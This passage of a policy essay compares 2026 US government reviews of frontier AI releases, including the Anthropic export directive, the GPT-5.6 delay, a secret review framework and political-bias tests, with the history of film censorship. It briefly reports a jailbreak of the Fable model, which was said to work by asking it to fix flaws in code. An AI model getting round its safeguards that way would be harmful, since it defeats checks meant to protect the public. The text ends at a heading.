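A company can also lose government business because of the limits it puts on its model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

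Federal courts have since reached different results under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes both rulings. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

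The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to certification, although the dispute did not depend on a test of Claude's values. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A government that reasons this way may not trust a good test result for long, since the developer can change the model after the test.

### The June 2026 order on new models

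The government's reviews of new releases grew out of concern about Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the new model had powerful cybersecurity abilities, which also made it useful to hackers. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

The order directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests that measures a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use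 the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

If a model proves very good at hacking, its high score on this benchmark only brings it into the review. The model does not fail, so the score has a different effect from a film examiner's bad report. The order does not specify what would satisfy the government once a model is under review, or what officials should do if the model worries them.

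The order's section on new models disclaims any authority to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on their release. Under another provision, common in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the procedure stops short of formal licensing and could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. It also described a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

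### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model built on Mythos that the company had just released to the public. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

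The letter did not give details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the safeguards that make Fable refuse dangerous requests. The company said that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether that account is complete.

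Before the launch, Anthropic spent weeks testing the safeguards with outside groups, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. Letting officials test the model did not protect Anthropic afterward. It had received nothing comparable to an Indian film certificate, which shields its holder from some later charges.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process written into law.

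The most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never sent one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

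For eighteen days, Anthropic needed a government license to let a foreigner use either Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and Fable began to return on July 1.

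Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. AI researchers use that word for a model's values, so it is an odd choice for a dispute about hacking. But the commitments reported at the time concerned security, and nothing public suggests that Lutnick was referring to the model's political answers.

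### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

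OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an AI newsletter article, reported that about 20 organizations took part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration approved customers case by case, but its criteria were unclear. OpenAI said that it did not prefer a staggered release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI nevertheless described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

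CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had given the company a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

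The public launch came thirteen days after the preview began, a short wait compared with Maryland's film appeals, in which one distributor waited six months for a final victory. But a distributor in Maryland received a formal refusal that it could challenge in court, whereas OpenAI received a request. If the administration had let the request stand, it is not obvious what the company could have appealed.

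### The framework that the public cannot read

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to finish the benchmark and work out the voluntary procedure. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met that deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. On August 4, officials went through the framework with more than a dozen AI companies.

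Most public information about the framework comes from people familiar with that meeting. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Customers can use closed models only through the developer's own service or its partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

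Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are exempt if an American company made them. According to Ramkumar, the Trump administration was trying to keep AI safe without slowing innovation. But the exemption is harder to justify on security grounds, because a developer could not recall copies of a dangerous open-weight model once people had downloaded it. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because customers reached it through services the company could cut off.

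In mid-October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Secrecy is a particular problem for companies that were not at the meeting. A coalition from the left and the right called for publication, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. An American newcomer whose closed model might be covered cannot read the rules, whereas any Chinese company can read China's national standard, although the regulator there keeps its official test questions secret.

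In September, six developers made a separate set of promises about the capabilities and alignment of their models. The companies will do the monitoring themselves, with outside auditors, and the White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

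### Is the release review a form of licensing?

Critics with different politics call this de facto licensing, because the system is voluntary on paper but companies do not release a model without the government's approval. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the 2025 AI Action Plan, made this argument as soon as Trump signed the June order, and by June 26 he thought events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get such a license, and the administration did not seem to know either.

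In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system. His argument depends on the order of events. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request to hold one back. Conner thinks OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls are now an implicit threat to every developer.

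The administration's case rests on the text of the order, which rules out mandatory licensing, and on what the reviews examine. If a program can find flaws in hospital or bank software, officials have a plausible reason to examine it before criminals get hold of it. The White House says that testing and meetings are voluntary and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The critics have the stronger argument about how the system worked in the summer of 2026. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if officials later raised safety concerns. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the arrangement a "soft compliance" system in which a company cannot refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). However, the evidence comes from only two companies. If a developer released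 a covered model over the government's objections and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence for the administration's position.

Even if this is licensing, officials look for different things than they do in film licensing. The benchmark measures hacking ability, and the objection to Fable was that users might get past its safeguards. That objection involves the model's conduct as well as its capability, since a safeguard works partly by making the model refuse requests. Neither the benchmark nor the objection is about what the model says on politics. Predictions from film review about delay or unclear standards may therefore apply to the release review, but predictions about political content apply mainly to the purchasing rules.

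Conner worries that this could change. He argues that the administration has already objected to "woke" AI and could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. He offers no evidence that it has done so, but the public would have little chance of finding out while the framework and the government's dealings with each company stay secret.

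## Vague standards and how reviewers fill them in

A legislature that creates a film board cannot watch the films the board will judge, so it writes a standard broad enough to cover any of them. Broad standards are also easier to pass, because legislators who would disagree about a particular scene can agree to ban "immoral" films.

American courts at first saw little problem with vague standards. When the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's film law in 1915, it reasoned that general words such as "moral" and "harmless" "get precision from the sense and experience of men". It assumed that a sensible examiner could recognize a harmless film. A dispute over a short Italian film in New York showed how much that assumption left to the examiner's judgment.

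### "Sacrilegious": *The Miracle*

In Roberto Rossellini's forty-minute film *The Miracle*, a simple-minded goatherd meets a bearded stranger and takes him for Saint Joseph. He gives her wine and apparently rapes her. She later finds that she is pregnant and believes it is the grace of God. The villagers torment her, and she gives birth alone in a church.

New York's examiners licensed the film twice, in March 1949 and November 1950. After it opened in Manhattan, the Legion of Decency, a private Catholic group, called it blasphemous, Cardinal Francis Spellman condemned it, and about 1,000 people picketed the cinema one Sunday. The Regents, who ran the state's education department, including its film examiners, received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against the film. In February 1951 they declared it sacrilegious and revoked the license, although neither the film nor the law had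 changed since the examiners approved it.

Religious opinion on the film was divided. Several Protestant ministers found nothing sacrilegious in it. The Vatican newspaper's critic objected to its "carnality" but did not call it sacrilege, while the Vatican's own film office called it an "abominable profanation". New York's highest court nevertheless thought the word "sacrilegious" was clear enough, and took it to mean that no religion should be treated with "contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule".

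The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed unanimously in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). Justice Tom Clark wrote that such a definition set the censor "adrift upon a boundless sea", with no charts except those of "the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies". Even a careful and tolerant censor, he wrote, would end up favoring one religion over another. Clark added that shielding religions from views they dislike is not a legitimate state interest that could justify stopping a film in advance. A clearer definition would therefore not have saved the ban.

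Justice Felix Frankfurter, who agreed with the result, looked at how New York had been applying the word "sacrilegious." The examiners did not publish or explain their decisions on particular films. Three of the fifty-odd reported appeals to the Regents concerned sacrilege, and in each the Regents announced whether the film was sacrilegious without describing the offending material. The law entitled a rejected applicant to a written report of the reasons, so a distributor could find out what was wrong with its own film but learned very little from decisions about other films. Censors in other states learned more, because New York mailed them its monthly bulletins of cuts.

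Frankfurter also explained why the license had survived until the protests began. A film that showed Christ as divine would offend some believers, and one that showed him as only an ethical teacher would offend millions of others. In a country with about 300 sects, a board that applied New York's definition literally would have to ban almost every religious subject, so in practice it would ban only the films that caused a substantial outcry. He thought this had been happening in New York. Appeals were not much help either. In his words, "the administrative first step becomes the last step", because a judge with no standard to apply cannot easily say that the board was wrong.

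### "Immoral": *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

After *Burstyn*, the Court struck down one censorship standard after another, often without explanation. In 1954 it reversed New York's ban on *La Ronde* and Ohio's ban on *M* with only a citation to *Burstyn*. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin's *The Censorship Ruling* (1954) described the decision as "few drab, colorless words". The Ohio ruling struck down the standard "moral, educational or amusing and harmless", which the Court had accepted in 1915. The Court also struck down a Texas city's rule against films "prejudicial to the best interests of the people".

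New York's legislature responded by defining "immoral". From 1954, a film was immoral if its dominant purpose or effect was erotic or pornographic, if it portrayed sexual immorality, perversion or lewdness, or if it presented such acts as "desirable, acceptable or proper patterns of behavior". The governor said the only aim was to make the law more precise.

Reviewers still disagreed about how to apply the definition. When a distributor submitted a French film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the examiners objected to three scenes and offered a license if the distributor cut them. On appeal, the Regents decided that the whole theme was immoral because the film presented adultery as acceptable, and that no cuts could fix this. An intermediate court unanimously ordered the state to license the film, but the state's highest court reversed that order by four votes to three. One judge in the majority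 doubted that the law was valid but wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to decide.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ban in *Kingsley International Pictures Corp. v. Regents* (1959), again unanimously, though not because the wording was vague. Justice Potter Stewart accepted the state courts' reading and held that New York had banned the film for advocating the idea that adultery may sometimes be proper. The First Amendment protects that opinion just as it protects advocacy of "socialism or the single tax". New York's more precise standard made it easier to see that the state was suppressing a viewpoint.

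The justices wrote six opinions and disagreed about whether the new words were clear. Clark thought the words still gave the censor a "roving commission", because one viewer may see an argument for adultery where another sees none. Justice John Marshall Harlan and two others had watched the film and seen only an unusual and rather pathetic love triangle. They considered the law a conscientious effort to fix the earlier one, and thought New York had misapplied it. Justice Hugo Black had not watched the film and did not think judges should review films one at a time. He argued that if the result depended on each justice's own idea of immorality, filmmakers could not know in advance what the law allowed.

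### "Not suitable for young persons": *Viva Maria*

In 1965 Dallas set up a board of nine unpaid members to decide which films were suitable for children under 16. One ground for restricting a film was that it portrayed "sexual promiscuity" in a way likely to encourage it. A film met that test if the board judged that it would probably give young people the impression that such conduct was "profitable, desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted".

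Five board members watched *Viva Maria* together, but eight voted to restrict it, and the board gave no reasons. Two members, a clergyman and a lawyer, later testified that several scenes went against "acceptable and approved behavior", but conceded that the film implied promiscuity without showing it. Both also acknowledged that sacrilege might have influenced the board, although the city's standards did not mention it. The trial judge found "two or three features" of the film unsuitable for young people, and said he was too busy to make detailed findings when asked for them.

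In *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance for vagueness, by eight votes to one according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas*. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that nobody had defined "sexual promiscuity", which could extend to all sex outside marriage. He rejected the defense that a court would hear each case afresh, because a judge with a vague standard also falls back on personal impressions. He also rejected the defenses that Dallas only restricted films by age and that it meant to protect children. On the same day, the Court upheld a New York law against selling minors material "harmful" to them, a term the law defined narrowly.

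Harlan, dissenting, thought the Court had demanded more precision from Dallas than it could manage itself. He pointed out that the justices had written 55 separate opinions in thirteen obscenity cases since 1957. Dallas had meanwhile tried to clarify its ordinance by defining promiscuity as "indiscriminate sexual intimacies beyond the customary limits of candor in the community", but this definition was also vague.

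Harlan was probably right that no wording will make reviewers agree about sex or religion. But Dallas could have required its reviewers to see a film before voting on it and to write down why they restricted it. Published reasons would have helped the next exhibitor predict what would be restricted, even if the ordinance stayed vague.

### India keeps the broad words

Justice William Douglas wrote in his *Kingsley* opinion that there would be room to argue for moral censorship if the US constitution allowed "reasonable" limits on speech, as India's does. The Supreme Court of India took up that argument eleven years later in *K. A. Abbas v. The Union of India* (1970).

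Khwaja Ahmad Abbas, a journalist and playwright, made *A Tale of Four Cities*, a documentary contrasting the lives of rich and poor Indians. The censors restricted it to adults with an A certificate because it included scenes of prostitution in Bombay, according to *K.A. Abbas Supreme Court Case*, a page in an online history of media classification. He was told in a letter of July 3, 1969, that he would have to delete certain shots to show the film to everyone. After he went to court, the film received an unrestricted certificate without the cuts, but Abbas also challenged the censorship system.

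Abbas challenged section 5B of the Cinematograph Act. Its first part lists the grounds for refusing a certificate, including public order, decency and morality, in words close to the constitution's list of permitted limits on speech. Its second part lets the central government issue directions to guide the board. He argued that the directions were too vague to be valid.

Chief Justice Mohammad Hidayatullah, writing for five judges, upheld censorship before release because films stir an audience's emotions more deeply than other arts do. He found that an ordinary person could understand the terms in the directions. Echoing *Burstyn*, he wrote that a law would fail if it left officials in a "boundless sea of uncertainty", but he did not think this law did. He criticized the government for listing forbidden subjects without telling the board how to distinguish a serious treatment of prostitution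 or rape from an exploitative one, but left it to the government to improve the directions.

Indian film boards could therefore keep applying terms that an American court would have struck down. "Public order" is no clearer than "sacrilegious", so the difference came mainly from the two constitutions and how much the judges trusted officials.

### "Core socialist values" becomes a list

China's 2023 interim measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", a broader phrase than any of those above. A developer could not test a model against that phrase alone. The later national standard breaks it, together with some ordinary legal duties, into 31 risks, but CSET's translation shows that the drafters left much open.

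Four of the five groups on the list end with a catch-all:

- "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations"
- "other types of discriminatory content"
- "other commercial violations"
- infringement of "other legitimate rights and interests of others"

Several of the specific entries are almost as broad, including "harming the national image" and "violation of business ethics". Another covers answers "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", so a well-supported minority view could fail because it contradicts popular opinion.

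The standard's minimum number of test questions for each risk also applies to its catch-all categories. For "other" prohibited content, a compliance team has to guess what the authorities might object to beyond what they have listed, then write at least 50 questions about it.

The company also has to write its own procedures for recognizing each of the 31 risks in a model's answers. If a chatbot remarks that a Chinese high-speed railway lost money, one company's graders may decide this harms the national image and another's may not. Both companies can then report the percentage of acceptable answers to a decimal place and compare it with the 90 percent pass mark, even though they are counting inexact judgments.

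The standard sets no pass mark for qualities that are difficult to score. It asks companies to make answers more accurate and helpful, but the assessor only checks whether the company has technical measures for doing so. The mix of Chinese and foreign training data has to be "reasonable". The standard does set percentages for refusals, because they are easy to count.

All this gives Chinese developers more guidance than New York gave film distributors, who had five adjectives and a phrase about corrupting morals or inciting crime. A developer can at least prepare for separatism, pornography and age discrimination. But the standard does not explain how an official will judge a borderline answer, and the regulator does not publish its decisions on individual answers. The developer has to submit the model to find out, much as a distributor had to submit a film.

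### "Ideological neutrality" becomes paperwork

Under the neutrality principle in the American purchasing rules, a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" makes the neutrality principle hard to test. An agency can show that a model writes better speeches for one party than for the other, but the gap may come from the training text rather than anyone's decision. Evidence of intent would more likely be in the developer's instructions to its staff or to the model. The rules also don't define "dogma." Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said the underlying order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The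 memo's definition doesn't mention those programs, so an official has to look to the politics around the order to decide what counts as ideology.

Vought's memo addresses these difficulties by having agencies request documents, without requiring them to request the results of any political bias test. The memo also allows the meaning to vary with the task. It suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. Axios observed that the guidance reads more like how the government handles high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears only in the title of the order.

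A vendor could therefore meet the minimum requirements without anyone measuring whether its model is neutral. That may be a sensible choice by officials who doubted they could measure neutrality.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Developers and academics tried several methods in 2025, and each method measured something different.

OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as giving personal political opinions, covering only one side, or declining to engage without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That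 rate is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and code, where political bias rarely arises.

Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used prompt pairs, the method Vought's memo gives as an example. It covered 150 topics with 1,350 pairs, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and willing. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The small gaps at the top deserve little weight because Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the answers.

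Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the pairs they both graded, while human graders agreed with each other on only about 85 percent. With that much human disagreement, a model scoring near a 90 percent pass mark could pass or fail depending on who grades it. AI graders would be more consistent, but two models can agree because they share the same bias.

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, for which 10,007 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. This method avoids relying on a developer's idea of balance, but it measures what Americans perceived in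 2025. An accurate answer could look slanted if the facts favored one party, and then the truth-seeking and neutrality principles would conflict.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), argue that no model can be completely neutral, because people choose its training data and decide which questions count as political. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, such as refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, or being open about bias. These methods can conflict with one another when a tester turns them into scores. OpenAI's test, for example, can count a refusal as a form of bias.

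Researchers can therefore measure particular kinds of unevenness fairly well, and a large gap such as Llama 4's is worth investigating. But they have not agreed on a single measure of "ideological neutrality", so an agency that picked one of these tests would also be choosing what neutrality means.

### The case for leaving the words broad

Officials have a reasonable argument for vague standards. New York's chief judge, Albert Conway, wrote in the *Lady Chatterley* case that if the state could ban only films that met the legal definition of obscenity, producers would use "craft" to stay just outside it while doing the same harm. A broad standard lets reviewers respond to tricks nobody foresaw. The argument is stronger for AI, because developers can train a model to do whatever a published test rewards, and users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

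The history of film review suggests two problems with vague standards. First, officials control how the standards adapt, and they may respond to pressure rather than to a new danger. The Regents, for example, adapted in 1951 because they were getting more letters. Second, vague standards hurt honest applicants as well as evasive ones. A distributor that wanted to obey New York's law could not find out what "sacrilegious" meant before paying for a print and an application.

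An authority could keep its test questions secret and still publish its interpretation of a vague standard, with examples of answers it has accepted and rejected and the reasons. Developers would then learn what the authority wanted without being able to memorize the test. Neither China's regulator nor the American agencies have published anything like this.

### A prediction about value words

Film review suggests that a state certifying a model's values will start with a broad word, break it into more specific rules under pressure from applicants or courts, and keep some discretion over whatever the rules leave out. New York's 1954 definition and Dallas's ordinance both followed this course. A film board judged one work at a time and had little to count except its cuts, but an examiner who samples thousands of a model's answers almost has to report a percentage. Broad value words for AI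 are therefore likely to become numerical checklists that measure what is easy to score, with officials keeping their discretion over the rest.

China fits the prediction closely, although it is a single case and its drafters knew from the start that they needed something software could test. The United States fits only in part, because officials kept their discretion but have not produced a checklist, and the percentages come from developers and academics. A federal contract that required a minimum score on paired political prompts would bring the American rules much closer to the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if an authority published criteria, including catch-alls, so clear that independent testers could apply them and consistently reach the same verdicts as its own examiners.

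## Review handed to the industry under review

Governments have often let the industry apply these standards itself. A private body examines the work, and the state keeps the power to intervene, for example by passing a law or withdrawing a license.

One reason governments delegate review is the volume of material. British broadcasters show tens of thousands of new advertisements every year, and a small government office could not watch them all before they aired. Another reason is expertise, especially for AI, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them. Delegation can also avoid legal limits on government. The First Amendment restricts American officials, not private companies, so a trade association could enforce rules on Hollywood that courts would not have let a state enforce.

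Companies have their own reasons to accept industry review. In the 1930s an American distributor faced six state boards and many city boards, and it was cheaper to satisfy one reviewer who knew what all of them would cut. Industry review can also head off a harsher law and burden competitors who had no part in writing the rules.

### Hollywood's own censor

The studios began regulating themselves to keep more states from creating censorship boards. In 1921 legislators in dozens of states proposed film censorship bills. The next year the studios formed a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired the postmaster general, Will Hays, to run it. In 1927 the association issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", based largely on what existing boards had been cutting.

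Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted a much fuller Production Code, which the association adopted on March 31, 1930. Its general principles were that a film should not lower its viewers' moral standards or win their sympathy for crime. More specific rules barred films from ridiculing religion, making adultery attractive, explaining how to commit a crime, or showing sexual relationships between black and white people. The code also called for fair treatment of other nations, which helped protect Hollywood's sales abroad.

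For four years the studios often ignored the Code. The association's reviewers could object to a film, but the studio could appeal to a jury of producers from other studios, who might soon need a favorable ruling themselves. In January 1934 Joseph Breen, a Catholic former journalist who had recently taken over the reviewing, objected to a bedroom scene in MGM's *Queen Christina*, but the jury overruled him. His predecessor, James Wingate, had also failed to enforce the Code despite having run New York's film examiners, so the problem was not simply a lack of experienced censors.

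Outside pressure gave the studios a reason to change the system. In 1934 Catholic bishops organized the Legion of Decency, and millions of people signed its pledge to stay away from indecent films. Philadelphia's cardinal told Catholics to avoid cinemas altogether. The Depression had already hurt ticket sales, and the studios could not afford a long boycott. Members of Congress had also proposed a federal film commission.

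That summer the association created the Production Code Administration, with Breen in charge. Member companies now needed the office's seal to release a film and faced a $25,000 fine, roughly $600,000 in today's money, if they released one without it. The association also abolished the producers' jury. Appeals now went to its board in New York, where company heads had more reason to worry about a national boycott than about a single scene.

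Breen's office reviewed the script first, when changes were still cheap. A studio sent in a story or draft, and the office answered with a letter listing what to remove or rewrite. Studios then submitted new pages, song lyrics and sometimes pictures of costumes. For *Casablanca*, the office told Warner Bros. that it could not approve the suggestion that Captain Renault made a habit of seducing women who needed exit visas. The writers toned this down, though an adult viewer can still tell what Renault is doing. Finally, Breen's staff watched the finished film and either granted a seal or asked for more cuts. The office's letters also warned studios what state and foreign censors were likely to remove.

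The fine was probably a weaker sanction than the studios' control of cinemas. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court noted that the five largest studios were affiliated with at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people, though they had interests in only about 17 percent of all American cinemas. First-run cinemas showed new films first and earned much of the money. An independent producer who wanted to show a film in them needed Breen's approval as much as MGM did.

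In 1946 the association withdrew the seal from Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* because of its suggestive advertising. Hughes sued under antitrust law and lost. He could afford to sell the film to cinemas that would show it without a seal, but few other producers could take that risk. The *Paramount* decision later led the big studios to give up their cinemas. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal and made money. Age ratings replaced the Code in 1968.

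Breen's office was strict, and New York's examiners found much less to cut once it began enforcing the Code. But it also served the studios' commercial interests. In 1936 MGM dropped a planned film of Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here*, about a fascist takeover of the United States, after Breen warned that it could cause serious trouble. MGM blamed the cost, and how much his warning mattered is unclear. Still, Breen worked for companies that sold films in Germany and Italy, which gave him a reason for caution that had little to do with protecting American audiences.

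### Supervised private review in Britain and Australia

The film industry set up the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) in 1912, and distributors' fees paid for its work. Because local councils usually followed the board's decisions, the government could get film censorship almost free and deny being the censor. The board still took care to protect the government. During the First World War its president, T. P. O'Connor, listed 43 grounds for cutting or rejecting a film, including relations between capital and labor, and scenes in India that showed British officers in an odious light.

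The Video Recordings Act 1984 gave this private board's decisions the force of law. Home video had brought unreviewed films into British living rooms, and newspapers campaigned against violent "video nasties". The act made it a crime to supply most videos without a certificate from an authority designated by the home secretary. He designated the board's senior officers, who had to give special regard to how likely people were to watch a video at home, where a child might see it. The board could issue certificates only if an appeals procedure existed.

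Those appeals had some effect. In 2007 the board refused a certificate to the violent video game *Manhunt 2*, but the Video Appeals Committee sided with the publisher. The High Court sent the case back because the committee had misunderstood the law on harm. In March 2008 the committee sided with the publisher again, and the board issued an adults-only certificate.

Clearcast, which checks British television advertising and is owned by commercial broadcasters, has much less legal power. It reviews scripts before filming and then the finished advertisements. It applies a code that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), another industry-funded body, administers under an arrangement with the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom. Broadcasters remain responsible for what they show, so they have a reason to want competent checks.

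The ASA can ban an advertisement that Clearcast has approved. In August 2019 it banned advertisements for Philadelphia cream cheese and Volkswagen under a new rule against harmful gender stereotypes, although Clearcast had cleared both. Clearcast can also be more cautious than a client would like. In 2018 it declined to clear the supermarket Iceland's cartoon about an orangutan and palm oil, because the film had come from Greenpeace and British law bans political advertising on television. Viewers could still watch it online, where it became widely known.

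Australia went further and let a company rate its own catalog. Netflix staff watch a program and tag matters such as violence, sex and drug use, and software converts the tags into an Australian age rating. Officials compared the tool's ratings with those of the government's Classification Board in a trial, and the match was close enough for the communications minister to approve the tool in 2016. The board can still check a rating and replace it with its own.

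An agreement rate is useful, but it can hide serious errors because most programs are easy to rate. If a tool and a board agree on 95 titles out of 100, the five disagreements might be trivial, or they might involve the violent programs that parents most wanted to know about. The direction of the errors also matters, since Netflix would usually gain more viewers from a rating that was too low than from one that was too high. Officials can measure these errors only because the board still knows how to rate programs itself.

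### The Family Viewing Hour

Delegation gives officials less legal cover if they push an industry into adopting the rules. In 1974 congressional committees told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, to report on what it was doing about sex and violence on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three networks and pressed them to act. CBS's president, Arthur Taylor, promoted a family hour. The National Association of Broadcasters then added it to the industry's code, and from September 1975 stations were to keep programs unsuitable for a family audience out of the early evening.

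Writers, directors and actors sued, along with Norman Lear's production company. CBS had moved Lear's comedy *All in the Family*, which joked about race, sex and religion, to a later hour. In *Writers Guild v. FCC* (1976), Judge Warren Ferguson ruled that Wiley had violated the First Amendment by threatening government action to get the policy adopted. A network could show gentler programs at eight o'clock, but it had to make that decision itself. Ferguson also objected to the broadcasters enforcing the policy through a joint code.

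An appeals court vacated the ruling in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. In 1983 the FCC found that Wiley had not coerced the networks, but that finding deserves limited weight because the agency was judging its own former chairman. Ferguson's account of how the rule came about is still useful. Wiley never ordered a network to move a program, but the networks knew that the FCC controlled their stations' licenses.

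The case is relevant to the voluntary American framework for AI. If officials privately urged companies to adopt a political standard and could use licenses or export controls as a threat, the companies' signatures would not show that they had chosen it freely. The companies might also be reluctant to sue. In 1975 writers and producers, not the networks, took the government to court.

### Who writes and runs China's tests

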